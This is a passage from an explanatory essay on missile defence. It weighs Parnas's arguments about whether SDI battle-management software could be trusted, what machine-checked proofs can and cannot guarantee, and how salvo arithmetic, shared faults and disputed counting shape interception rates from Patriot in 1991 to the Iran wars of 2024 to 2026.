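A missile defence battle would be over before anyone could repair the software. Parnas thought that military software became reliable only through repairs made in the field. He wrote that the US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that debugging notes were found on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

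SDI's software would have strict deadlines, since an interceptor fired too late is useless. Programmers usually guarantee deadlines by working out the heaviest possible load and building a timetable around it. But SDI's designers could not calculate a worst case, because the load would depend on how many missiles and decoys the enemy launched, and the available computing power would depend on how much of the network survived.

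In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) argued mainly that SDI could not earn trust through years of use and repair, because its first real use would be in a nuclear war. Telephone exchanges and airliners also have software with too many states to test, but people come to trust them after years of use and repair, so having too many states to test does not by itself make a program untrustworthy.

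Better programming methods would help, but Parnas did not expect them to make the SDI software reliable enough. In 1977 he had begun rewriting a navy program with the best academic methods. The project should have taken two to four years but was still going on eight years later. The methods reduced the number of errors but did not remove them all. They also worked best for people who had already built a similar system, and nobody had built one similar to SDI.

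Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". This is weaker than saying that the system must fail. It might have stopped every missile in an attack, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would. He went further when he wrote that he could not build the software himself, whatever resources he had, and that he did not expect 20 more years of research to change that. His six difficulties support this engineering forecast less well than they support his doubts about whether the system could be trusted.

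### Could engineers test the shield in parts?

The panel that Parnas left, the Eastport Study Group, answered him in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The panel agreed with him that battle management was the hardest problem in the programme. It criticised contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating the software as an extra that would account for less than 5% of the cost. But it thought engineers could develop suitable software within several years if the whole system had a simpler design.

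The contractors had planned a central file of every object in flight, which all parts of the system would share. The panel preferred a looser design, in which small groups of satellites would track and shoot at targets on their own. Each group would send summaries up a chain of command and receive general orders. The satellites would sometimes waste shots by firing at the same missile, but the panel estimated that close coordination would improve performance by only about 20%.

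The looser design was also meant to solve the testing problem. If the groups hardly depend on each other, engineers can test one group and infer how the whole system will perform. The Eastport Study Group compared this with the way planners judge offensive missiles. If a missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners expect about 80% of such missiles to hit theirs in a war, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* similarly argued to the public that many small computers with separate software were less likely to fail catastrophically than one large system.

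This reply depends on the groups failing independently, but satellites that run the same software share its mistakes. Suppose each of 100 satellites has an 80% chance of working. If they fail independently, there is a better than 99% chance that at least 70 will work. If instead they all contain the same error, and the enemy's tactics have a 20% chance of triggering it, there is a 20% chance that none will work. On average 80 satellites work in both cases, so tests of a single satellite would not reveal the difference. Separate teams could write different software for each group, but all the teams might make the same wrong assumption about Soviet decoys.

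The Office of Technology Assessment found other weaknesses. The panel had not released the analysis behind its figure of 20%. Satellites that share less information must each do more, such as tracking more objects and telling warheads from decoys, so each needs more complicated software. The saving in communications might also be small, because exchanging a little data reliably requires nearly the same procedures as exchanging a lot.

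For some tasks, coordination is worth much more than 20%. In the Office's example, 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, half of which face one warhead each and half three. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it fires them at warheads chosen at random, about 312 targets survive. If it first protects the targets that face one warhead and then as many of the others as it can, 666 survive. SDIO planned to use this tactic from the first stage. The tactic requires an overall picture of the attack, and the Eastport panel accepted that such choices had to be made near the top of the chain of command. The looser design therefore suits the boost phase better than the midcourse phase.

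The two sides debated in 1985 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, the chairman of the Eastport panel, defended the software's feasibility against Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Seitz argued that engineers understand hierarchies well and can build reliable systems from separate modules. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, turned recordings of the debate into a university course. He summarised Parnas's position as "We can't test it" and Seitz's reply as "We can build it", and judged that Seitz had not refuted Parnas.

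Bowyer admits that his summary is oversimplified, and it does not do justice to the panel's written report. The panel proposed running the real software through very large numbers of simulated battles and feeding simulated attacks to satellites already in orbit. Such tests would expose many programming errors, but they would not reveal a wrong assumption about the enemy if the programmers had built the same assumption into the simulation. Engineers usually check a simulation by comparing its predictions with real events, which nobody could do for a nuclear battle in space.

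### Telephone exchanges, space shuttles and other precedents

Supporters of SDI also pointed to large software systems that worked. At the debate, Cohen cited the space shuttle. Parnas replied that NASA could postpone a launch up to the last second, but a president could not telephone Moscow to postpone a war.

Bowyer later compared SDI with five other uses of computers, including the shuttle, nuclear power plants and fighter jets. He considered six difficulties:

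- the need to respond at once
- the need to interpret sensor data
- sensing conditions that nobody controls
- an enemy who tries to fool the system
- an enemy who chooses how the contest starts
- the need to coordinate many computers

Only SDI had all six. The fighter jet came closest, with four and part of a fifth, and its software improves through repeated flights.

*Computing for SDI* (1985), a set of drafts kept by the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy, makes the strongest argument from existing software that SDI's software could be reliable without being tried in battle. It points out that no principle of computer science limits the size of a reliable program, and that it was too early to judge SDI's software because nobody had yet chosen the sensors or weapons. It adds that many existing programs contain parts for emergencies that are too dangerous to stage, and that engineers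 make these parts reliable with simulations and mathematical proofs. Its main example is AT&T's telephone switching software, which was about as long as the 10 million instructions then expected for SDI and worked when AT&T turned it on, though nobody had tested it from end to end.

The drafts are right that no theorem rules out reliable software for SDI. This is a good answer to Anthony Ralston, whom the August *Statement on SDI* (1985) quotes as saying that software problems "doom it to failure". It does not answer Parnas's main conclusion, which was about evidence, because a program may be free of serious errors even though nobody has grounds to believe that it is.

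The point about emergencies is stronger, because the operators of a nuclear power plant do trust emergency software that they have never used in a real accident. However, a reactor overheats according to physical laws that do not change, and no adversary redesigns the reactor to defeat the software.

The telephone example is weaker than it looks. The July draft gives the size of AT&T's program as about 10 million instructions, while the August draft gives it as nearly 50 million lines. Designers and maintainers of the switching systems at AT&T's Bell Laboratories also rejected the comparison in a letter to Congress, which the Office of Technology Assessment quotes. They wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, despite rigorous tests. New software contained about one error in every thousand lines. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense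 Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 thesis by Adams, reports estimates of 10 million to more than 40 million lines for SDI's software. At AT&T's error rate, SDI would have started with about 10,000 to 40,000 errors.

Most of those errors would have been harmless, but a telephone company can also live with serious ones. It reroutes calls around a broken exchange, reinstalls the old equipment and tries again. The Office compared SDI with the telephone network and with Safeguard, the anti-missile system of the 1970s, on features that usually go with dependable software:

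| Feature | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of heavy use | Yes | No | No |
| Surroundings that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that do little harm | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that seldom change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier systems that engineers understand well | Yes | Yes | No |

A third draft, the December *Statement on SDI* (1985), argues that software had caused far fewer failures than hardware in the space programme, so SDI could afford to spend more on software if it had to. The draft says this impression comes from reading newspapers and proposes a proper survey. Even if a survey had confirmed the impression, spending more would not have made a realistic trial possible.

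### What Congress's advisers concluded

The Office of Technology Assessment had both Parnas and Seitz on its advisory panel, but the office alone was responsible for its conclusions. It found a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the system would fail catastrophically in its first battle. It defined a catastrophic failure as a fall to 10% or less of the expected performance, so a defence expected to stop 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped 1,000 or fewer.

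The Office went further than Parnas in one respect, judging that failure was reasonably likely and not only that success was unknowable. It based this judgement on the record of other large software systems. It gave no figure for the likelihood and said that no good method existed for calculating one.

The software might not even have passed its peacetime tests. Each new Soviet decoy or tactic would have forced SDI's programmers to change it, so the Soviet Union would have partly controlled the pace of changes. Changes introduce errors, and Adams reports estimates that a programmer who fixes one error has a 5% to 50% chance of creating another. Removing 1,000 errors would therefore take between about 1,050 and 2,000 repairs. In old and heavily altered programs, each repair can create more than one new error on average, which makes the program worse.

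SDIO replied that the software problems were manageable and that it could test the system adequately. It also pointed out that the United States had deployed the Minuteman nuclear missile and the Aegis ship defence without testing either as a complete system. The comparison is partly fair, because both superpowers relied on being able to carry out a full nuclear attack, which neither had ever tested. But the parts of a missile defence system depend on each other much more than Minuteman missiles do, so testing the parts separately is weaker evidence of how the whole system would perform.

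Despite its confidence, SDIO spent little on making its battle management software dependable. By mid-1987 it had committed about $276 million to battle management, including some $78 million for simulations but only $3.1 million for systems that keep working after a fault and $2.5 million for new methods of producing dependable software. SDIO's own *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative* later found that the testing technology SDIO expected to have would fall short of what the system needed.

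Some experienced developers told the Office that the attempt was still worthwhile. They would have started with the best-understood part of the defence, tested each stage as realistically as possible, and abandoned the project if they could not show that it was trustworthy. This is a sensible way to find out what can be built, but it can be expensive because the country has to maintain its other defences in case the project fails. It also cannot provide a realistic test of the finished system.

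### Replacing deterrence or strengthening it

Whether untrustworthy software mattered depended largely on the shield's purpose. Adams writes that Parnas and Cohen disagreed partly because they understood Reagan's speech differently. Parnas took Reagan to mean that the shield should make nuclear weapons useless, while Cohen thought any progress towards a defence would be a major achievement.

Official statements moved towards Cohen's view. In a January 1985 pamphlet quoted in the Eastport report, the White House described the purpose as finding technologies with "potential for strengthening deterrence". SDIO told the Office of Technology Assessment that neither it nor Reagan had ever aimed for a perfect shield against an unlimited Soviet attack. Reagan's speech gives this some support, since it treats arms control as part of the solution. But Reagan had also asked for a future in which American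 security no longer rested on the threat of retaliation, and a shield that only made that threat more effective would not have achieved this.

An example shows how far the two goals differ. Suppose that Soviet planners think a surprise attack on American missile silos has an 80% chance of success. The United States then builds a shield that has a 50% chance of working and would defeat the attack if it worked. The planners' chance of success falls to 40%, which may be low enough to deter them. The shield has strengthened deterrence even though the United States does not know whether it works. Now suppose that the United States trusts the same shield enough to give up its nuclear missiles. There is a 50% chance that the country has no protection and no means of retaliating.

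*Computing for SDI* briefly notes that a defence does not have to be perfect to deter. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that the Soviet Union could not have been certain the shield would fail, but listed reasons to doubt that the extra uncertainty was worth the cost. The threat of retaliation was already strong, and Soviet planners already had to allow for some of their own missiles failing. Moving American missiles around might have complicated an attack more cheaply. The Soviet Union could also have built its own shield, which would have made American retaliation less certain.

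Soviet leaders could have responded to a defence that might not work by building more missiles. If the defence then failed, more warheads would have landed than if nobody had built it. Uncertainty about the defence also would not have deterred Soviet planners who were confident they could defeat it. The Office noted that they might have had a secret way to do so, perhaps an error planted in the software by a saboteur.

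Parnas's argument is therefore strong against replacing deterrence with the shield and much weaker against using the shield to strengthen it. His 1986 paper accepts that the United States cannot abandon deterrence if nobody can trust the shield. A shield that supplemented the nuclear missiles did not need software that anyone could vouch for, but it did need to be worth more than other ways of spending the money.

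### What machine-checked proofs change

Parnas argued in one essay that program verification could not rescue SDI. Verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it should do. His main objection was that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for SDI. In addition, the programs that researchers had proved correct were well under 500 lines long, and long proofs tended to contain mistakes, especially when only the author read them. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on very unrealistic assumptions.

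The length of a proof is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In October 2026 Axiom Math published a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large family of mathematical structures. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to write about 43.1 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a similar 13-million-line proof that AI agents finished in 11 days.

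These proofs also address Parnas's worry about careless readers. A core program called the kernel checks each step, so people need to read only the definitions and the final statement. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a fault in a published argument for one of the theorems involved, and that their proof uses a different argument.

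Axiom's proof has slightly more lines than the 40 million once estimated for SDI, but verifying one line of program can take many lines of proof. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, reported in 2009 that verifying 8,700 lines of program took about 200,000 lines of proof, or roughly 23 to one. At that ratio, a proof as long as Axiom's would cover just under 2 million lines of program, a fifth of the lowest estimate for SDI, though the ratio may be quite different for proofs written by AI. The two mathematical projects show that a proof can be long enough for a large program, but not that anyone has verified a working program as large as SDI's.

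The specification is a harder problem. A proof about a program shows how it will behave if certain assumptions hold. Suppose engineers expect decoy balloons to cool by five degrees a minute in space and warheads by less than one. They write a program that fires at anything cooling by less than one degree a minute, and prove that it will never fire at a balloon that cools as expected. The enemy then puts a small heater in each balloon, so that it cools by only half a degree a minute. The program follows its specification and wastes its interceptors on balloons. The proof is still correct, but it covers only balloons that cool as the engineers expected.

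The proof would also need assumptions about the sensors, for example that an infrared reading is always within a tenth of a degree of the true temperature. Nuclear explosions could violate this assumption by heating the background or blinding the sensor, and the proof would then guarantee nothing. Mathematicians avoid this problem because they choose their own definitions, such as that of a finite simple group, and no opponent can change them.

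This is how a proof might help with each of Parnas's difficulties:

| Difficulty | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Too many states to test | The program meets its specification in every state | Whether the specification is right |
| Unknown enemy weapons | The program handles every target that fits a written description | Targets that do not fit it |
| Damage to the network | The system still works after any loss within a stated limit | Greater or different damage |
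| No realistic trial | Nothing about the real battle | Whether the assumptions are true |
| No time for repairs | The program has fewer errors that need repair | What to do when an assumption proves false |
| Strict deadlines | The program is on time if the attack and the damage stay within stated limits | Larger attacks |

AI agents might also be able to rewrite software during a battle, which no programmer could have done in 1985. They would have to work out what had gone wrong while missiles were already in flight, then use the repair without a realistic trial.

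Parnas's essay on artificial intelligence holds up less consistently. He expected AI to give little help in building reliable software and automatic programming to bring no substantial change. That forecast is now out of date, because AI agents write millions of lines of checked proof. He mainly criticized "expert systems", programs built from rules of thumb collected from human experts. He objected that there might be no experts to consult, since perhaps nobody could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. Modern AI can learn from examples without an expert's rules, but for this task it would need examples of decoys that the enemy keeps secret.

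He also distrusted expert systems because their developers added a new rule whenever they found a case the old rules did not cover. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. Developers of modern AI work similarly when they find failures and retrain the system. Success on the cases they have collected is weak evidence that the system will handle a case an enemy has designed to be different.

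Proofs are most useful for the parts of a defence whose specification does not depend on the enemy. NORAD could have specified in 1979 that test data must never reach a live warning screen, and that every missile count sent to a command post must match a sensor report. Engineers could now try to prove that a system meets such requirements, and do the same for the links between the older systems that Golden Dome is meant to join. The specification would have to cover hardware faults, because a faulty chip, not a programming error, caused the false counts of June 1980.

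## What several imperfect interceptors can achieve together

Interceptors sometimes miss even when the software is faultless, so missile defences usually fire several at each target. How much this helps depends on why they miss. A second interceptor can make up for a loose wire in the first, but not for a radar error that sends both to the wrong place.

### Four shots at one warhead

The single-shot kill probability, p, is the chance that one interceptor destroys its target. It misses with probability 1 − p. If misses are independent, n interceptors all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one hits is

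1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GMD has hit its target in 11 of 20 flight tests. If p is therefore 0.55, four interceptors fired at each warhead all miss with probability 0.45⁴, or about 4%, so the defence stops about 96% of warheads. Against ten warheads, the expected leakage (the average number that get through) is about 0.4.

In October 2017 President Trump said that American missiles could knock out an incoming missile 97% of the time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Hyping US Missile Defense Capabilities Could Have Grave Consequences* traces such claims to this formula, with four interceptors and p = 0.6. The group has long criticised missile defence. In *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time*, Grego (2017), one of its physicists, objected that North Korea was unlikely to send only one missile. If it sent five, and the defence fired four interceptors at each with p between 0.4 and 0.5,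 the chance of at least one missile getting through would be 28% to 50%.

### Faults that all the shots share

Now suppose that in 10% of engagements a common-cause failure makes all four interceptors miss. For p to stay at 0.55 overall, each interceptor must hit 61% of the time in the other engagements (0.55 ÷ 0.9). The defence then stops 0.9 × (1 − 0.39⁴), or 88%, of warheads. Expected leakage from ten warheads triples, from 0.4 to 1.2.

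| Interceptors per warhead | Stopped if misses are independent | Stopped if 10% of engagements have a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 80% | 76% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 90% |

The first row shows why tests with one interceptor at a time cannot reveal the problem. The last shows that buying more interceptors cannot solve it. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, put this in a general formula:

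chance of stopping a warhead = P × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]

P is the chance that no shared fault occurs, and k is the single-shot kill probability when none does. The chance of destroying a warhead never exceeds P, however large the number of shots, n. A defence needs P to be at least 0.978 to have an 80% chance of stopping all ten warheads in an attack. Wilkening, a Stanford researcher, thought defences might work fairly well against simple threats. He considered four shots per target a reasonable upper limit, because too many interceptors in flight at once can overload the defence.

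Defences with the same average leakage can differ in how the leaks are spread across battles. If the fault occurs independently in each engagement, the chance that at least one of ten warheads gets through rises from 34% to 72%. If it affects the whole battle at once, that chance is only 29%, but every warhead gets through in one battle out of ten.

A design flaw is the most obvious shared fault. Grego mentions a guidance problem in GMD's interceptors that took nearly a decade to diagnose and fix. A software error can also affect every interceptor, as a clock error did in one Patriot battery in 1991. The defence may also mistake a decoy balloon for the warhead, and then even four perfect interceptors would leave the warhead intact.

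A defence may also lose a radar. Cicurel (2026), in *The Eroding Shield*, reports that in the war that began on 28 February 2026, Iran struck an early-warning radar in Qatar worth about $1.1 billion and a missile-defence radar in Jordan. Cicurel works at JINSA, a Washington institute that favours close military ties with Israel. He warns that poorer tracking can force crews to fire more interceptors at each missile or cause the interceptors to miss.

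Some runs of misses in combat seem to have a shared cause. In November 2017 a Saudi Patriot battery reportedly fired five interceptors at a Houthi missile aimed at Riyadh's airport. The American Physical Society panel, which is sceptical of missile defence, says the warhead flew over all of them and exploded at the airport. Five interceptors with p = 0.55 would all miss only 2% of the time if their failures were independent. Either p was much lower against that missile or the shots failed for a common reason.

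### Adding a second layer

A layered defence attacks a missile at several stages of its flight, with different interceptors. Israel's Arrow-3 works above the atmosphere, Arrow-2 and David's Sling work inside it, and Iron Dome was built for short-range rockets. If L₁ is the chance that a warhead gets through the first layer, L₂ the second, and so on up to the last layer, m, then

chance of stopping the warhead = 1 − L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₘ

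Suppose the defence in the example divides its four interceptors equally between two layers. If misses are independent, each pair lets 20% of warheads through and both pairs together let 4% through, as before. The division helps when each layer has its own faults. If each layer suffers a shared fault in 10% of engagements, independently of the other layer, each lets 24% through and the two together stop 94%. If one radar guides both layers and causes all the faults, the figure drops back to 88%.

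Layers therefore need separate sensors as well as separate interceptors. Wilkening calculated that two layers would have an even chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of 100 only if faults common to both affected no more than about one engagement in 1,000. He added that there are few ways to test for such faults under realistic wartime conditions.

### What a crew saves by looking first

Firing all four interceptors at once wastes most of them, since the first often hits. With shoot-look-shoot, a crew that could check after each shot and fire again only after a miss, up to four shots in total, would use an average of 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + 0.45³, or about 1.7, interceptors per warhead. Ten warheads would take about 17 interceptors on average instead of 40, and the crew would still stop 96% of the warheads. Firing in pairs, with one check between them, would take about 24.

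Shoot-look-shoot saves interceptors only if the first one reaches the warhead early enough for a second to be launched and still arrive, which reduces the area each site can protect. Wilkening estimated that covering the continental United States this way would take four to nine sites, each with its own stock of interceptors. For a small national defence, the extra stocks would cancel the saving.

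Firing again only at warheads that survive the first shots also depends on a reliable check. Suppose the crew fires in pairs and the sensors report 10% of surviving warheads as destroyed. The defence then stops 94% of warheads instead of 96%, because the crew doesn't fire a second pair at some of the survivors. The opposite mistake, reporting a destroyed warhead as intact, only wastes interceptors. A crew that distrusts its sensors should therefore fire again when in doubt, but the more often it does so, the closer it comes to firing everything at once.

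### How decoys multiply the bill

A defence has to fire at every decoy it cannot rule out. If ten warheads each come with two perfect decoys, the defence faces 30 targets and needs 120 interceptors to fire four at each. With GMD's 44 interceptors, it could fire two at each of 14 targets and one at each of the other 16. The expected number of warheads getting through would rise from 0.4 to 3.3, even if misses were independent.

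Partial discrimination reduces the number of interceptors needed, but some warheads get through because the defence mistakes them for decoys. Suppose the sensors recognise 95% of warheads and mistake 20% of decoys for warheads. On average, the defence then needs 54 interceptors to engage 9.5 warheads and 4 decoys. It also ignores an average of 0.5 warheads, which brings total expected leakage to 0.9 warheads, more than double the figure without decoys.

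Decoys also make shoot-look-shoot less efficient. If an interceptor passes through a balloon decoy without visible effect, the crew sees what looks like a surviving target and fires again. In Wilkening's model, as the number of such decoys grows, shoot-look-shoot ends up using as many interceptors as firing them all at once.

### Why the same leakage can be a success or a disaster

Israel can let many conventional missiles through because each does limited damage. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, note that the warheads Iran fired in 2024 can destroy or damage reinforced concrete only within about 10 to 20 metres. At least 32 missiles hit Nevatim air base that October, but the base stayed open. People elsewhere had time to shelter, and very few were seriously hurt.

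Defenders can choose to let some missiles fall, as Iron Dome does with rockets heading for open ground. According to figures quoted by the American Physical Society panel, it disables 80–90% of the rockets it engages, but only 40–45% of all those fired at the area it defends. For conventional rockets, the lower figure may reflect a choice to save interceptors.

A defence against nuclear missiles has to stop all of them. Fetter and Wright estimate that one Hiroshima-sized weapon exploding above Tel Aviv would kill 100,000 people. If a defence had an 85% chance of stopping each of ten nuclear missiles, there would be an 80% chance of at least one getting through (1 − 0.85¹⁰). To reduce that to 10%, the defence would need a 99% chance of stopping each missile, or 99.8% if there were fifty.

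Fetter and Wright are arms-control academics who oppose a national shield, but their arithmetic does not depend on that view. The running example falls well short of their standard. A 96% chance of stopping each warhead leaves a 34% chance that at least one of ten explodes. If the ten missiles were conventional, however, an average of 0.4 hits would be an excellent result.

### Patriot in 1991

Patriot's first wartime use against ballistic missiles showed how hard it is to count successful intercepts. The army's project manager said it had succeeded against 70% of Iraq's Scud missiles. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), April testimony by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the two main documents behind this claim did not support it. In September a fuller GAO review found strong evidence of a destroyed target, such as Patriot fragments in a wrecked Scud, for about 9% of engagements. Another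 16% had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot came close. The army had not collected the data needed to determine the actual success rate.

According to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology relied heavily on 140 television recordings to argue that Patriot had destroyed no Scud warheads. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) describes many misses and a few hits that left the warhead intact. Such a hit could count as a success for the interceptor even though it failed to protect the people below.

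In *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (1999), Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues reviewed the dispute for a panel set up by the American Physical Society. They found an "absolute contradiction" between the army's scores and the videos, and concluded that the army should have used the videos. Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman defended Patriot against the review in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999).

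Wilkening put Patriot's single-shot kill probability at 0.09 to 0.25, "and possibly lower". These limits match GAO's 9% and the 25% it reaches with weaker evidence included. But GAO's percentages are a poor estimate of that probability, because they measure how often evidence of a kill survived rather than how often Patriot hit. The record still rules out any confident claim of 70%. Interception was difficult partly because Iraq's badly built missiles broke up as they fell, producing accidental decoys and swerving unpredictably.

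### One video, two success rates

After Iran's attack of April 2024, an Israeli spokesperson said that the defences had intercepted 99% of the drones and missiles. Fetter and Wright counted the ballistic missiles separately. About half of the 110 to 130 ballistic missiles failed on their own. Of the 50 to 70 that threatened Israel, nine or ten hit. If the defences engaged all of the missiles that threatened Israel, they stopped 80% to 87% of them. Including the slow drones and the failed missiles in the count raises the figure to 97%.

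For the October 2024 attack, analysts had a video that a photographer filmed from a suburb of Amman. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors*, a post on an arms-control blog that doubts the lesson carries over to the United States, used it to judge the interceptors that work above the atmosphere. The video shows 18 Arrow-3 launches, and the US Navy reported about a dozen more interceptors, making 30. By the blog's count, 180 missiles reached space and 165 came down towards Israel, so 15 had disappeared. This can mean two quite different things:

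| How the defence fired | Missiles engaged | Missiles stopped | Rate per target | Kills per interceptor fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interceptor at each missile | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Two interceptors at each missile | 15 | 15 | 100% | 0.5 |

The blog's author guesses that the defenders fired in pairs. If so, p must have been well above a half, because a pair of interceptors with p = 0.55 stops a missile only 80% of the time, and the chance of stopping all 15 would be about 3%. The footage doesn't show which interceptor was meant for which missile, so it can't confirm whether they fired in pairs.

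Even the 15 is uncertain, because some of those missiles may have broken down in flight. Fetter and Wright took Israel's count of 181 launches and assumed about 10% failed at launch, which leaves about 165, the number the blog saw arriving. By that estimate, the interceptors in space might have hit nothing, although the navy reported several successes.

Lower down, the blog found that the defences stopped about 80% of missiles over the Tel Aviv area but 65% at Nevatim. Iran may have overwhelmed the base's defences, or Israel may have saved its interceptors for the city. Fetter and Wright arrived at a similar rate of 80–85% for the missiles that the defence engaged. If it fired two interceptors at each missile, the chance p that a single interceptor would stop its target was about 0.55 to 0.6.

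### Israel's 86% in June 2025

The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* reports that defences intercepted 86% of ballistic missiles and over 99% of drones during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The ministry develops the systems it evaluated. *Israel stopped 86% of missiles and 99% of drones in Iran conflict*, from the Israeli business paper CTech, relies on official figures and reports about 550 missiles and about 30 deaths.

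The ministry describes the 86% as a share of missiles launched towards Israel. Cicurel (2025), in *Burn Rate*, instead takes it as a share of those the defences tried to stop. The military counted 36 hits on populated areas. If these were the 14% that got past, the defences must have engaged about 258 missiles. JINSA's own count was 574 missiles fired and 57 hits. Several success rates follow:

| What the percentage measures | Calculation | Result |
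|---|---|---|
| Interceptions among missiles engaged, with the military's count of hits | 222 ÷ 258 | 86% |
| Interceptions among missiles engaged, with JINSA's count of hits | 201 ÷ 258 | 78% |
| Interceptions among all missiles fired | 201 ÷ 574 | 35% |
| Missiles fired that hit no populated area | 517 ÷ 574 | 90% |

The figure of 258 is inferred from the official percentage, so it cannot confirm that percentage. Still, a pro-Israel institute had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of hits. The 21 extra hits the institute counted account for the entire difference between 86% and 78%.

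The rate also seems to have fallen during the war. Ynetnews' *This is how Iran penetrated Israel's air defenses during the war*, an Israeli site's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that the military gave figures of 90–95% during the fighting and 86% afterwards. If 86% is the rate for the whole war and the defences stopped 92% in the first half of the engagements, they stopped only 80% in the second. The size of the fall is uncertain, however, because The New Arab's *Israeli army says air defences failing to intercept up to 10%* (2025), on a news site often critical of Israel, reports that the army gave a figure of 80–90% on 16 June.

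According to Newser's *Iran got better at outsmarting Israel's missile shield*, another summary of the *Journal*'s report, Iran had switched to firing smaller waves of missiles in the daytime, from more places and at varying intervals. Small waves should be easier to stop than one large one. *Shallow Ramparts*, from the US research institute FPRI, attributes part of Israel's success to the smaller waves, since none matched the size of the October 2024 attack. Iran may have gained more from being unpredictable than it lost by firing fewer missiles at once.

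### Over 90% in March 2026

By late March 2026, Iran had attacked more than a dozen countries with about 3,770 drones, 1,560 ballistic missiles and 28 cruise missiles. Cicurel's *The Eroding Shield* credits American, Israeli and Arab defences with stopping over 90% of the missiles and drones combined. Drones had scored over 180 hits and ballistic missiles over 90, but Iran had fired more than twice as many drones. Per weapon fired, drones hit about 5% of the time and ballistic missiles about 6%, although the report treats drones as harder to stop. The hit rate was much higher against ships, with 14 of 26 known projectiles hitting them.

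Lappin's *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles*, published by a pro-Israel news service, reports that the military claimed a 92% interception rate for Israel alone, against more than 400 missiles. Yet Cicurel found that the share of missiles hitting populated areas rose from 3% in the first two weeks to about 27% between 13 and 22 March. The rise came mostly from cluster warheads, which scatter 24 to 80 small bombs over several miles. Hitting such a missile inside the atmosphere may still release the bombs, and Israel sometimes let the bombs fall to save interceptors. But on 21 March Israel tried several times to intercept two missiles with large single warheads and failed, and the missiles injured nearly 200 people in Dimona and Arad.

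The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles* quotes the defence analyst Federico Borsari, who thought the defences had done quite well but called the official data too fragmentary for high confidence. He cited Israeli military statements that reported nine hits by single warheads and 30 cases of cluster warheads by 27 March. Armstrong (2026), in *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*, gives about 450 missile attacks on Israel in roughly the same four weeks. If all 39 cases count as failures, 91% of the missiles *fired* did not get through. The military's 92% may therefore be a share of missiles fired. The same measure for June 2025 gives 90% or 94%, depending on whose count of hits is used, so the apparent improvement from 86% to 92% may not be real.

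Some official interception figures omit the number of weapons fired. The Elrom Center at Tel Aviv University reports, from Emirati government data, that the United Arab Emirates intercepted 537 ballistic missiles and 2,256 drones before the ceasefire of 8 April. These totals show how much the country's defences intercepted, but their success rate cannot be calculated without the number fired at the country.

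### When interceptors run short

Achieving these rates also required many interceptors. From videos of the June 2025 war, Arms Control Wonk counted at least 39 launches of THAAD, an American interceptor for missiles near the end of their flight. Cicurel scaled this up to 92 for the whole war, or 14% of the American stock. FPRI, citing officials quoted in the press, puts the number at over 150, about a quarter of those the United States had bought since 2010. The higher figure is more credible because the videos covered only some of the attacks.

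After fighting resumed in 2026, Park, of the Washington research institute CSIS, estimated in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that the United States had about 250 THAAD interceptors and fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors. Park judged the air defence campaign largely successful but warned that the shortage might force commanders to take more risks.

The salvo formula shows what those risks involve. Suppose a commander has 250 interceptors with p = 0.55 and independent misses, and more missiles are coming than they can stop:

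| Interceptors per missile | Missiles engaged | Missiles stopped | Share of engaged missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62 | 60 | 4% |
| 2 | 125 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 250 | 138 | 45% |

If the missiles carry ordinary explosives and would all do similar damage, firing one interceptor at each stops the most missiles. A commander who expects one of the first few missiles to be nuclear would fire four interceptors at each of those few and accept running out much sooner.

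## What tests can show about reliability

The right number of interceptors to fire depends on p, the chance that a single interceptor hits its target, and estimates of p come mostly from tests. Missile defence tests are few and expensive, and their conditions are easier than those of war. Even a perfect test record is weaker evidence of a high p than people tend to assume.

### How many successes support a claim

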